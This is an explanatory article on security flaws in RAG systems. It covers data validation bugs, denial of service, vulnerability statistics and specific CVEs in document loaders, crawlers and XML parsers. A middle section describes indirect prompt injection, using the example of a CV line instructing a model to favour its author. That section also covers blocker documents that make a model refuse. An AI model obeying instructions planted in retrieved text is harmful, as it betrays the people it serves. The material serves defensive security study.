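# Security vulnerabilities in retrieval-augmented generation: data validation flaws and denial of service

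## What is a RAG pipeline, and where does untrusted data enter it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. Software first searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the question. Companies use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from their own contracts, manuals and support tickets. Besides the model, such an assistant needs a lot of conventional software: file parsers, a database, web services and the code that joins them. Much of this software is only a few years old, and it handles files and text that outsiders may have written. Trend Micro, a security company that searched the internet for exposed RAG servers in November 2024, reported that two problems were prevalent in such software: data validation flaws, where code fails to check its input,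 and denial of service, where an attacker stops the service from answering its users.

### Origin and uses

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a text-generating model with 400 million parameters to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. On Natural Questions, a test of real search-engine queries, this system got 44.5 percent of answers exactly right, compared with 34.5 percent for a model with 11 billion parameters and no index.

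Lewis and colleagues also showed that swapping the index changes the system's answers without retraining the model. They asked it who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, once with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and once with one from 2018. It was right about 70 percent of the time with the index from the matching year, and 12 percent or less with the other. They counted the ability to edit the index directly as an advantage, and it does help keep answers current, but it also means that anyone who can write to the index can change the answers without access to the model.

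Companies use RAG because their most useful knowledge is private, so no public model has seen it (*AI Assurance*, 2026). Further training on company texts does not solve this problem when the texts change every week. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many companies run the whole system on their own machines because data protection rules such as the European GDPR restrict sending personal data to outside model providers.

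Cost is also a factor. Trend Micro observed that RAG often works well enough with a smaller model on the company's own server. Research on this is mixed. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that small and mid-sized models with a larger document collection often rival much larger models with a smaller one, though the tiniest models gained less. But *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that retrieval frequently lowered accuracy on general questions for models below 7 billion parameters, and that even at 7 billion the model used a correct passage only about 15 percent of the time. Questions about private documents are somewhat different, because the model has no correct answer of its own that retrieval could override.

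Self-hosting matters more for security than the size of the model, because a company that runs its own database and model server (the program that loads a language model and answers requests to it) must also patch and protect them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), an interview study with 13 practitioners, found that most of the systems were prototypes that answered questions in one specialist domain, and that preparing the documents was still a main difficulty.

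### One document and one question

Suppose a customer opens a support ticket and attaches a PDF about a billing dispute. Weeks later, an employee asks the company's assistant how long customers on annual contracts have to claim a refund. The PDF and the question enter different parts of the pipeline, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides into an offline part (ingestion) that indexes each document once and an online part that runs for every question.

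Ingestion starts with acquisition, when a connector copies the ticket and its attachment out of the ticketing system. An orchestration framework, typically LangChain or LlamaIndex, supplies connectors for many such sources and links the later stages together. The next stage is parsing. A PDF is a binary file containing fonts, compressed streams and internal references, and a document loader has to extract plain text from it, along with metadata such as the page number, source address and date. HTML and Word files need their own parsers. Developers seldom write parsers themselves and instead use open-source libraries such as pypdf, Apache Tika or Unstructured.

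The models that index the recovered text accept only a limited length, often 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the software usually has to split the text into chunks. According to *Modular RAG* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), large chunks preserve context but include irrelevant text and take more computation to process, while small ones can lose the context needed to understand a sentence. Neighbouring chunks often overlap a little so that an idea spanning the boundary stays intact in at least one of them.

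An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *RAGExplorer* (2026) gives as examples bge-m3, which anyone can download, and text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI offers as an online service. Each embedding is stored in a vector store with its chunk's text and metadata. A company can run a vector store such as Chroma or Weaviate itself, or use a hosted service such as Pinecone. The customer's PDF is now a few rows in the same database as the company's own policies.

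The same embedding model converts the employee's question into numbers, and the vector store returns the k chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The value of k is a setting (Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 and 10). Some systems then reorder the results with another model, called a reranker. The orchestration code puts the chunks, the question, and the developer's instructions into one prompt and sends it to a model server such as Ollama or llama.cpp, or to a cloud provider, where the model writes the answer.

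In this basic design, the model plays no part in retrieval and only formulates an answer from the material it is given, as Weber (2026) stresses in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. Weber distinguishes this from agentic RAG, where model-driven agents decide what to look up and call web searches, company search engines or databases as tools. Agentic systems draw on more sources, including some that nobody indexed or reviewed beforehand.

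### How the search chooses

The retrieval step fits in one line. Write E for the embedding model, q for the question and d for a chunk:

retrieve(q) = the k chunks d with the highest sim(E(q), E(d))

The function sim measures closeness. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Gao and colleagues give the dot product u · v as the usual alternative, which also depends on the vectors' lengths.

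Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question has the embedding (1, 0) and the store holds three chunks.

| Chunk | Dot product with (1, 0) | Length of chunk vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | about 0.906 | about 0.99 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With k = 2, the store returns the chunks at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.8). The second chunk is not very close to the question, but it is included because the search returns k chunks however poorly they match, unless the developer has set a minimum score.

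If an outsider adds a fourth chunk at (1, 0), perhaps by writing text that closely resembles the expected question, its similarity is 1, so it ranks first and pushes (0.6, 0.8) out of the results. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a chunk, whether it is true, or whether the person asking has permission to read it, so another part of the system has to check these things if they matter.

### The trust boundaries

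A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a potentially hostile party into software that relies on it. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) draws these boundaries for RAG, based on an analysis of 43 publications. It divides the pipeline into 11 modules and identifies 8 attack surfaces, places where an attacker can act on the system directly. Seven modules form the main sequence, two exist only in systems that index knowledge graphs or images, and two (memory and orchestration) apply across the sequence.

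| Module | Task | Direct attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| Document acquisition | Fetch files and records | Documents |
| Preprocessing | Turn files into clean text | None |
| Vector indexing | Embed chunks and store them | None |
| Query handling | Prepare the question for search | Query |
| Retrieval | Find the closest chunks | Retrieval |
| Post-retrieval | Reorder or filter the chunks | None |
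| Generation | Produce the answer from the prompt | Generation |
| Graph indexing (optional) | Store entities and their relations | Graph |
| Multimodal encoding (optional) | Embed images and other media | Multimodal input |
| Conversational memory (optional) | Keep earlier exchanges | Memory |
| Agentic orchestration (optional) | Let a model choose actions | Orchestration |

Nouyep and colleagues regard two boundaries as essential. The first is acquisition, where outside documents, which an attacker may have written, enter the pipeline and then persist in storage. The second is generation, where retrieved passages enter the prompt and can directly influence the output. The customer's PDF crosses both, possibly months apart, and by the time it reaches the prompt it looks like any other company text.

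An assistant that indexes incoming email lets anyone who knows an employee's address add text to its knowledge base. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how much of a company's knowledge base outsiders write. It is a synthetic collection of about 500,000 documents for an invented software company, intended to match the mix of sources in real ones. About 120,000 of the documents are email threads. Others include customer-facing support tickets, sales records and transcripts of meetings with external parties. Wiki pages and other structured documentation, which people tend to picture when they hear "knowledge base", account for about 5,000, or one percent. These proportions are estimates.

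Researchers have concentrated on this entry point. Of the 38 attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued, 16 start from the document surface. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that work mainly by planting content before retrieval. These figures cover academic attacks, most of which target the model's answers, so they are a poor guide to bugs in the surrounding software.

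The decomposition also obscures the risk in preprocessing. It classes preprocessing as internal, with no attack surface of its own, because an attacker can reach it only through acquisition. That describes the route correctly, but acquisition may only copy bytes, and the parser is the first program that has to interpret them. A malformed file therefore enters at acquisition and does its damage in preprocessing, which a reader of the diagram might assume is protected. The diagram also omits administrative interfaces. Trend Micro found that Ollama accepts network requests to create, copy or delete models, and an exposed interface of that kind lets an attacker bypass the document route.

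Missing access control is another gap, and often a deliberate one at first. The blueprint by Weeger and colleagues is designed to let a company start with a basic stage, which retrieves documents and answers questions, and move to an enterprise stage by adding access control, filters on inappropriate requests and monitoring as it needs them. If the company stops at the basic stage, its assistant will reveal the contents of any indexed document to any user.

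### The vocabulary of security flaws

Security engineers classify the harm an attack can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can alter data or results without authority, and availability means that legitimate users can get the service when they need it. Xu and colleagues apply these categories to RAG, where an attacker may extract protected documents, steer the system towards content the attacker has chosen, or make it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions.

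Denial of service (DoS) is an attack on availability. The simplest form is crashing a server, but an attacker can also stall it with a request that takes hours to process, or run up a bill that forces the owner to switch it off. RAG systems are also open to an attack that older software isn't, in which a planted "blocker document" can make the model refuse to answer a question while every server runs normally.

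Data validation is the checking of input before code relies on it. The checks concern four properties, and a RAG pipeline has occasion for each:

- **Form:** whether a file that claims to be a PDF has the structure of one.
- **Size:** whether a small compressed file will expand to fill the disk.
- **Origin:** whether a text comes from the legal department or from a stranger.
- **Permission:** whether the person asking may see the chunk that the search has found.

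A data validation flaw is the absence or failure of such a check.

Three abbreviations recur in reports of these flaws. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly known vulnerability in one product, such as CVE-2024-39720 in Ollama. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, such as uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches it, what access or help the attack requires, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high score means an attack would be serious, not that one is likely.

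The categories overlap. Trend Micro lists CVE-2024-39720 as both a data validation bug and a denial-of-service bug. Both labels fit, because a missing check causes the crash. The CWE catalogue also fits conventional code better than it fits language models. Nouyep and colleagues could match 14 of their 16 poisoning attacks only to CWE-345 (insufficient verification of data authenticity), which is so broad that it hardly distinguishes one attack from another.

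### Flaws in code and flaws in reading

When a parser mishandles a malformed PDF, the flaw is in particular lines of code. A developer can usually reproduce it with the same file, add the missing check and release a new version. Depending on the flaw, an attacker may be able to crash the process, read a file on the server or run a program there.

A model can obey an instruction in a retrieved passage even when the code works as intended. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone hides instructions in data that the system is likely to retrieve, and the model follows them. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted code. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the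 example of an employer who asks a model to assess a job candidate's CV, in which the candidate has inserted a line telling the model to recommend that candidate above all others. The model receives the employer's request and the candidate's line in the same stream of text. A passage that contains no instructions can also do harm by confusing the model or contradicting the true source.

Both kinds of flaw begin with unchecked input. Developers wrote the parser expecting well-formed files, and wrote the prompt-assembly code expecting passages to contain information rather than commands. A parser can reject files that violate the format's specification, and can limit file size and processing time, but no specification separates honest text from hostile text. For example, "Refund claims need approval from the finance department" may be company policy or an attacker's invention, and you can't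 tell which from the wording. The pipeline therefore has to rely mainly on checking where a passage came from, and once a chunk is in the vector store, that check is only as reliable as the metadata saved with it.

The two kinds can also combine. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to other programs can pass a planted instruction on to them. In an agentic system, a retrieved passage may lead the model to request a file or a database query, and conventional code then receives that request as input. If the developer wrote that code assuming that requests from the model are safe, it has a data validation flaw that a sentence in a customer's PDF can trigger.

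## Which kinds of flaw are found most often in RAG software?

Trend Micro said that data validation flaws and denial of service are prevalent in RAG components and cited nine CVE numbers, five of them for Ollama. It did not count how many flaws of each kind exist. Other researchers have since done so, though mostly for language-model software in general. Their counts support the claim about data validation, partly because the term covers so many kinds of flaw. Denial of service accounts for about 4 percent to about 30 percent of the flaws they counted, depending on whose code they examined and how they classified the flaws.

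How researchers sort flaws affects how many of each kind they report, because one flaw can involve both data validation and denial of service. In CVE-2024-39720, for example, a missing check causes Ollama to crash. Researchers who sort by cause will file that flaw under a heading such as "out-of-bounds read" and report little denial of service, while those who sort by effect will report more of it from the same set of flaws.

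SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* describes CVE-2026-45829, a flaw in the vector store ChromaDB that lets a remote attacker take control of the server process without logging in. Trend Micro had earlier noted that ChromaDB had no known CVEs, but the product was only two years old at the time, so this was weak evidence that its code was sound.

### Flaws in the projects' own code

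Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They gathered 4,157 reports from two public vulnerability databases, four security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They removed reports that predated ChatGPT, concerned unrelated projects or duplicated others, which left 597. After reading these, they dropped 68 more that were off topic or had too little detail to classify, leaving 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects.

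Two of the researchers classified the reports independently, and a third settled disagreements. To measure how well the two agreed, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree on 20 percent of cases by chance and actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is 0.64 / 0.80, or 0.8. The two labellers reached a kappa of only 0.65 on a first sample of reports. They then went over the guidelines together, reached 0.91 on a second sample, and stayed above 0.8 for the rest. So they applied the categories consistently, although other researchers might have defined them differently.

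| Class | What goes wrong | Flaws | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | A crafted file name reaches files outside the intended directory | 121 | 22.9% |
| Injection | Input reaches a shell, database or browser, which runs part of it as a command | 91 | 17.2% |
| Improper access control | Users can see or do things they have no right to | 76 | 14.4% |
| Handling of LLM resources | The program loads a model file, prompt template or dataset without adequate checks | 54 | 10.2% |
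| Externally controlled references | A user supplies an address or path, and the server follows it | 43 | 8.1% |
| Incorrect calculation or exceptional conditions | The program reads past the end of its data, divides by zero and the like | 32 | 6.1% |
| Unchecked model output | The program trusts code, queries or web content that the model wrote | 24 | 4.5% |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | A request uses up memory, processor time or disk | 23 | 4.4% |
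| Other | | 65 | 12.3% |

Path traversal, injection and externally controlled reference flaws all occur when code uses a file name, command or address from an outside source without checking it. Together they account for 255 flaws, or 48 percent. If checking permissions also counts as validation, access control flaws bring the total to 331, or 63 percent. Data validation flaws are common by either count, but the category is so broad that the same is probably true of most software with a web interface.

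The table lists only 23 denial-of-service flaws, which is an undercount because it sorts flaws by cause. Reading past the end of data or dividing by zero often crashes a program, and the row for LLM resources includes 6 cases of memory corruption in code that parses model files. Adding all of these gives 61 flaws, or 11.5 percent. This figure is rough because some of these flaws won't stop a service and some flaws in other rows will.

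The row for LLM resources also includes 6 validation errors in loading RAG resources, such as outside knowledge bases and vector stores. The total for RAG ingestion may be higher, because Wang and colleagues kept this row for problems they considered specific to language-model systems. A document loader with an ordinary path traversal bug would probably appear in the first row.

### Which components the flaws are in

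Wang and colleagues also sorted the 529 flaws by the type of project.

| Component | Projects | Flaws | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and operations tools | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
| Training frameworks | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks, including LangChain | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| RAG frameworks | 2 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Model serving | 9 | 21 | 2.3 |
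| Data pipelines | 4 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Vector databases | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Other | 6 | 28 | 4.7 |

RAG frameworks and vector databases account for 29 of the flaws, or 5.5 percent. Nouyep and colleagues object that the study treats RAG as one component among many, which does limit its use here. Its tables list the classes of flaw for the whole set and the number of flaws in each component, but not the classes within each component, so they don't show whether path traversal is also the most common class in RAG frameworks. The average of 10.5 flaws per RAG framework is based on two projects.

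However, 5.5 percent understates a RAG system's exposure, because a working assistant also has a front end, a model server and usually an orchestration framework. The categories also overlap. AnythingLLM counts as a front end, but it also indexes and searches its users' documents. Trend Micro listed CVE-2024-45846 as a vulnerability of the vector store Weaviate "when used with MindsDB", while Wang and colleagues traced it to unsafe code in MindsDB, a separate product that connects to Weaviate.

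*Towards Reliable Vector Database Management Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, counts 26 vulnerabilities in four vector databases: 13 in Milvus, 8 in Qdrant, 3 in Weaviate and 2 in Chroma. That is three times as many as in the larger study, which covered one fewer product, so the total depends heavily on which projects and reports the researchers include. The paper also classifies 321 ordinary bugs that the products' developers had fixed. Of these, 43.0 percent made the software behave incorrectly, for instance by returning wrong results, and 23.1 percent made it crash or hang. In *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems* (2025), which covers 1,463 bug fixes, crashes make up 15.1 percent of symptoms overall and 40.7 percent in Qdrant.

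A bug that crashes a database is a security flaw only if an attacker can trigger it. Many of these bugs probably don't meet that condition, but neither paper tested for it. Still, software that crashes this often is a reasonable place to look for denial-of-service flaws.

### Flaws in the packages they import

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found denial of service to be the most common type of vulnerability. The study used Snyk, a vulnerability database, to check the 482 Python packages imported by 52 open-source language models whose code is on GitHub. Of the 890 vulnerabilities found, 262 were denial of service, or 29.4 percent. (The paper's conclusion gives 32.5 percent, which doesn't match its own table.) Out-of-bounds memory access came next with 62, followed by buffer overflow with 53. Path traversal, the largest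 class for Wang and colleagues, had 29.

The two results are compatible because they describe different code. Wang and colleagues counted flaws that developers of language-model software made themselves, often in web interfaces that accept file names and commands from users. Liu and colleagues counted flaws in the libraries that such software depends on. Three packages accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws: TensorFlow, a library for training models; Django, a web framework; and Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. Machine-learning packages had 206 of the 262 denial-of-service flaws. These packages do much of their work in compiled code, where malformed input tends to crash the process.

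The studies also cover different periods. The dependency counts peaked in 2021, when TensorFlow alone had 200 of the year's 239 vulnerabilities, but Wang and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities that old. The 52 repositories also hold code for building and running models, rather than software a company would install to search its contracts. A RAG system that sends its prompts to a separate model server may import none of the three packages. Even a project that imports a vulnerable package may never call the faulty function, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The 29.4 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for RAG software, but it is good evidence that counting only developers' own mistakes misses many denial-of-service vulnerabilities.

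Whether code counts as a project's own or as imported also depends on whose project it is. LangChain is its developers' own code, but it is a dependency for a company that builds an assistant with it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined the libraries behind 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications. LangChain had 24 critical vulnerabilities, second only to Pillow, an image-processing library with 36. Forty-nine percent of the applications depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability.

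Developers may be slower to fix denial of service than other flaws. Liu and colleagues read 100 security fixes that model developers had accepted into their code, 79 of which upgraded a dependency. The upgrades often fixed out-of-bounds access and remote code execution but rarely denial of service, even though it was the most common flaw in the packages. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first. That is sensible for someone training a model, who can restart a crashed job, but a company whose support staff depend on an assistant all day might rank the flaws differently.

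### What the counts leave out

These figures cover only reported flaws, so they partly reflect where people have looked. Of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 (66 percent) came from huntr, a bug bounty platform. That share is somewhat inflated, because when the same flaw appeared in several sources, the researchers kept only huntr's copy, but the platform's influence is still large. Bounty hunters go where there is a reward and favour flaws they can demonstrate quickly. Path traversal in a web interface is easy to demonstrate, whereas a flaw that appears only after hours of heavy load takes much more work to prove. This may be part of the reason path traversal ranks first.

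Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, can't serve as an independent check, since 148 of their 180 vulnerabilities also came from huntr. They searched the main Python and JavaScript package registries and found 778 packages that they classed as RAG frameworks and 673 as vector databases. Wang and colleagues' samples are small by comparison, with flaws from only two RAG frameworks and three vector databases.

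Wang and colleagues included only projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year. Of the 567 projects that qualified, 77 account for all 529 flaws. The other 490 may have been more secure, or security researchers may not have examined them. The criteria would have excluded a small document loader maintained by one person, as well as the connectors that companies write for their own ticketing systems.

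In the packages that Liu and colleagues studied, the median vulnerability was 56.2 months old when it became public. TensorFlow dominates that figure, so it may not apply to RAG software. If it does, most flaws in the early versions of RAG software are only now becoming public. ChromaDB, for example, dates from October 2022 and is not yet 56.2 months old.

### Counts from 2026

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database of security advisories for terms such as "langchain", "ollama" and "chroma", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from a stored file, and with some file formats this can run code that an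 attacker has put in the file.

Three of their ten most common weaknesses can exhaust a server: slow regular expressions (text-matching rules that take an extremely long time on certain inputs) with 14, allocation of resources without limits with 12, and uncontrolled resource consumption with 11. The table compares the three studies on the classes they all report.

| Class | Wang and colleagues, own code (529) | Shifat and colleagues, advisories (295) | Liu and colleagues, dependencies (890) |
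|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 121 (22.9%) | 18 (6.1%) | 29 (3.3%) |
| Cross-site scripting (injection into web pages) | 31 (5.9%) | 19 (6.4%) | 30 (3.4%) |
| Resource exhaustion or denial of service | 23 (4.4%) | up to 37 (12.5%) | 286 (32.1%) |

The last row includes slow regular expressions in all three columns, which is why the figure for dependencies is higher than 262. The middle figure is an upper limit because one advisory can carry several labels. The first two columns sort flaws by cause and the third mostly by effect, so the figures in this row are not perfectly comparable.

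Path traversal makes up nearly a quarter of flaws in the first column but only 6 percent in the second. Developers may have learned to avoid it, or huntr's contributors may have reported an unusual amount of it. Either explanation fits the data. Shifat and colleagues also collected advisories more broadly, and 35 of theirs concern packages that have little to do with language models. They read 100 of the more relevant advisories closely and judged that 17 involved unbounded resource consumption, which is consistent with a denial-of-service share well above 4.4 percent. Only one involved a weakness in vectors or embeddings.

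They found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language-model software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger set in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They studied the 230 open-source projects on huntr's list but collected the flaws from three general vulnerability databases, which avoids part of the huntr bias. Only 41 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities required a language model to act during the attack, such as by writing code that the program then ran. Path traversal, cross-site scripting and resource exhaustion were prominent among the rest.

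The 41 flaws that Ma, Rong and colleagues classed as specific to language models make up 1.4 percent of their total, whereas Wang and colleagues put 18.5 percent of theirs in that category. The gap is largely due to Wang and colleagues including flaws in loading model files, where an attack succeeds before the model generates any text. Ma, Rong and colleagues regard those flaws as conventional. The closest match to the 41 in Wang and colleagues' study is the 24 cases of unchecked model output, or 4.5 percent. Of the 41, 51.2 percent were rated critical.

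*AI Raises the Stakes. Win the VulnOps Game*, from Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, reports 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up 34.6 percent from the year before, and projects 3,600 for 2026. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports that 48.9 percent of the AI-related CVEs with a severity score are rated high or critical. These totals cover far more than RAG. They also rise when more people search for flaws, so they don't show that the software is getting worse.

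### Release pace

Trend Micro said that fast development made flaws hard to track. Between March 2023 and late 2024, llama.cpp had more than 2,500 releases, or around four a day. Ollama and Weaviate released about once a week, and ChromaDB about every two weeks. Trend Micro suggested that llama.cpp's pace might explain why so few of its vulnerabilities were known. But it also said that developers who release this often can fix a bug soon after someone finds it.

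Later evidence for that advantage is mixed. About a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time, and the ChromaDB flaw was still unpatched when SecurityWeek reported it. In the dependencies that Liu and colleagues studied, developers had fixed 68.9 percent of vulnerabilities before they became public. Another 28 percent were fixed afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, so attackers could read about those flaws before users could install a fix.

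A fix also protects only the users who install it. Companies often pin a fast-moving library to one version so that an update can't break their code, and the pinned version keeps its flaws. Among packages with at least one known vulnerability, Liu and colleagues found a median of 155 released versions, 99 of them vulnerable. About 20 percent of the exact version pins in the repositories they studied pointed to a vulnerable version. Of the looser rules, which accept a range of versions, 28.5 percent included a vulnerable one, although a fresh installation would normally pick the newest version in the range.

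## How can loading a document compromise the pipeline?

Most of the flaws Wang and colleagues counted were traditional ones, such as injection and access control flaws. Document loaders are exposed to such flaws because outsiders control much of their input. The sender of an email names its attachments, whoever writes a web page chooses its links, and a PDF can refer to files outside itself.

Ingestion also tends to run unattended. When a ticket arrives, a connector copies it and a parser opens it before any employee sees it, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to click on anything. The ingestion process is a valuable target because it usually holds keys to the systems it copies from and can write to the vector store.

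Automatic file-type detection is convenient, but it adds to the exposure. Attias (2026) explains in *DESTRUCTURED* that the Unstructured library works out a file's type from its extension, declared content type or internal headers, then calls the matching parser. It can do the same for each attachment inside an email. Files uploaded through a single button may therefore reach many parsers, including some for formats the company never meant to accept.

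A malicious document can get past a check on its file extension. In *How We Hacked the Pipes*, Yibelo (2026) tested web applications that accept file uploads and got most of them to pass a file with a trusted extension to Ghostscript, an interpreter for the page-description language PostScript. In one test, the file name ended in .pdf but the contents were PostScript. A memory bug in Ghostscript's font loader then let a crafted document escape the program's sandbox and run commands on the server. Yibelo tested general web applications, but a RAG pipeline that converts pages to images may well call the same libraries.

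Document loaders are easy to overlook in a risk assessment. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott et al., 2025) lists eleven risks, and a faulty parser fits only under the catch-all for unknown vulnerabilities. The paper uses "input validation" to mean detecting malicious content or instructions in prompts and documents, but most checks that loaders need are simpler, such as checking that a file path is inside the expected folder.

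### File names and archives

A loader often saves a file to a temporary folder before parsing it. The simplest way to choose the location is to join the folder's path to the name that came with the file. This is safe only if the name contains no path components. In a path traversal attack, the name includes enough steps up to the parent folder (`../`) that the loader saves the file outside the temporary folder, anywhere on the disk where the process may write.

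Attias found a flaw in Unstructured's loader for Outlook messages (CVE-2025-64712). The loader wrote each attachment to disk under its original name before extracting any text, so an attacker could choose the location and contents of a file. The attacker could then make the server run their code by overwriting a scheduled job or a Python package.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 in OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. It affects only installations where a developer has turned on attachment processing. The damage an attacker can do also depends on the account the loader runs under, since an ordinary account can't overwrite system files.

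Many developers may use Unstructured without knowing it, because LangChain and LlamaIndex offer loaders that call it internally. On GitHub, Attias found about 10,000 files that use it directly and about 100,000 that use LangChain's community document loaders, though many of those loaders handle other formats. Unstructured released a fixed version, 0.18.18, nine days after Attias reported the flaw. It didn't publish the CVE details until 88 days later, on February 3, 2026, because it was waiting for large customers to upgrade the copies on their own servers. During that time, users of the free library could install the fix but hadn't been told they needed it.

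Archives have the same problem, because a ZIP file stores a path for every file inside it. RAGFlow, an open-source RAG engine, unpacked archives without checking those paths, according to *CVE-2026-24770 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. This flaw also has a score of 9.8, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24770* (2026). But RAGFlow fetched the archives from another server in its pipeline, which runs the document parser MinerU, so an attacker would probably have to control that server or what it sends back.

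The safest fix is to discard the supplied name, generate a new one and keep the original only as metadata. If the folder structure matters, as it may in an archive, the loader should work out each file's final path and reject any file that would land outside the target folder. Deleting suspicious characters from the name is less reliable because the same path can be written in several ways.

### Addresses that a loader fetches

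A firewall keeps outsiders away from a company's internal services, but a web crawler on the company's server is already behind the firewall. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker supplies an address and gets the server to fetch it. A common target is the metadata service that cloud providers run for each virtual machine, which can return the machine's access credentials.

LangChain's JavaScript crawler, RecursiveUrlLoader, follows links from a starting page, and a default setting is supposed to keep it on the same site. The code checked only that each link began with the same characters as the starting address, so an attacker could get past it by registering a domain that began with those characters and continued differently (GCVE, *GHSA-GF3V-FWQG-4VH7*, 2026). The crawler also didn't check for private network addresses. Anyone who could post a link on a crawled page, such as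 a forum, could exploit these flaws.

Version 1.1.14 compares the protocol, host name and port as a unit, and blocks private addresses and metadata services. OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026), published two weeks after the first advisory, describes a flaw in this fix. The new code checked the first address but not redirects, so a public page could send the crawler to an internal address. Version 1.1.18 checks the address of every redirect before following it.

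GitLab's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026) describes the same mistake in a LangChain text splitter for Python, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2743* (2026) describes it in a web loader of Open WebUI, a self-hosted interface for language models. In all three cases, the software that fetched the page followed redirects by default, so a developer who saw a check followed by a fetch in the code might think nothing was missing.

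Whether the attacker can read what the server fetched depends on the application. In a RAG system, the page normally becomes a chunk, so an attacker who can question the assistant may be able to retrieve it.

The severity scores differ more than the flaws do. LangChain's redirect flaw scores 4.1 and Open WebUI's scores 7.7. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65958* (2025) lists a score of 8.5 for an earlier Open WebUI flaw that let any logged-in user submit any address. LangChain's score is based on the attack needing some action by another user and revealing little. But the advisory says an attacker could obtain cloud credentials, which can be very valuable, so a company that runs the crawler in the cloud should probably treat 4.1 as too low. GCVE also suggests running the crawler on a network with no route to internal services, which would help even if the next version of the check had another gap.

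### XML inside a PDF

Some PDFs contain forms in XFA, a format based on XML. An XML document can define entities, which are placeholders that the parser replaces with other content. An external entity takes its content from a file or a web address. In an XML external entity (XXE) attack, an attacker submits a document with an external entity that points to a file on the server or an internal address, and the parser fetches it. In a RAG pipeline, the stolen content could end up in the extracted text and then in the index.

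Apache Tika is widely used in document ingestion pipelines, according to Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika*. Its core package had an XML external entity (XXE) flaw from version 1.13 to 3.2.1. *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025), from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, reports a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. The usual fix is to configure the XML parser to refuse external entities, which text extraction rarely needs.

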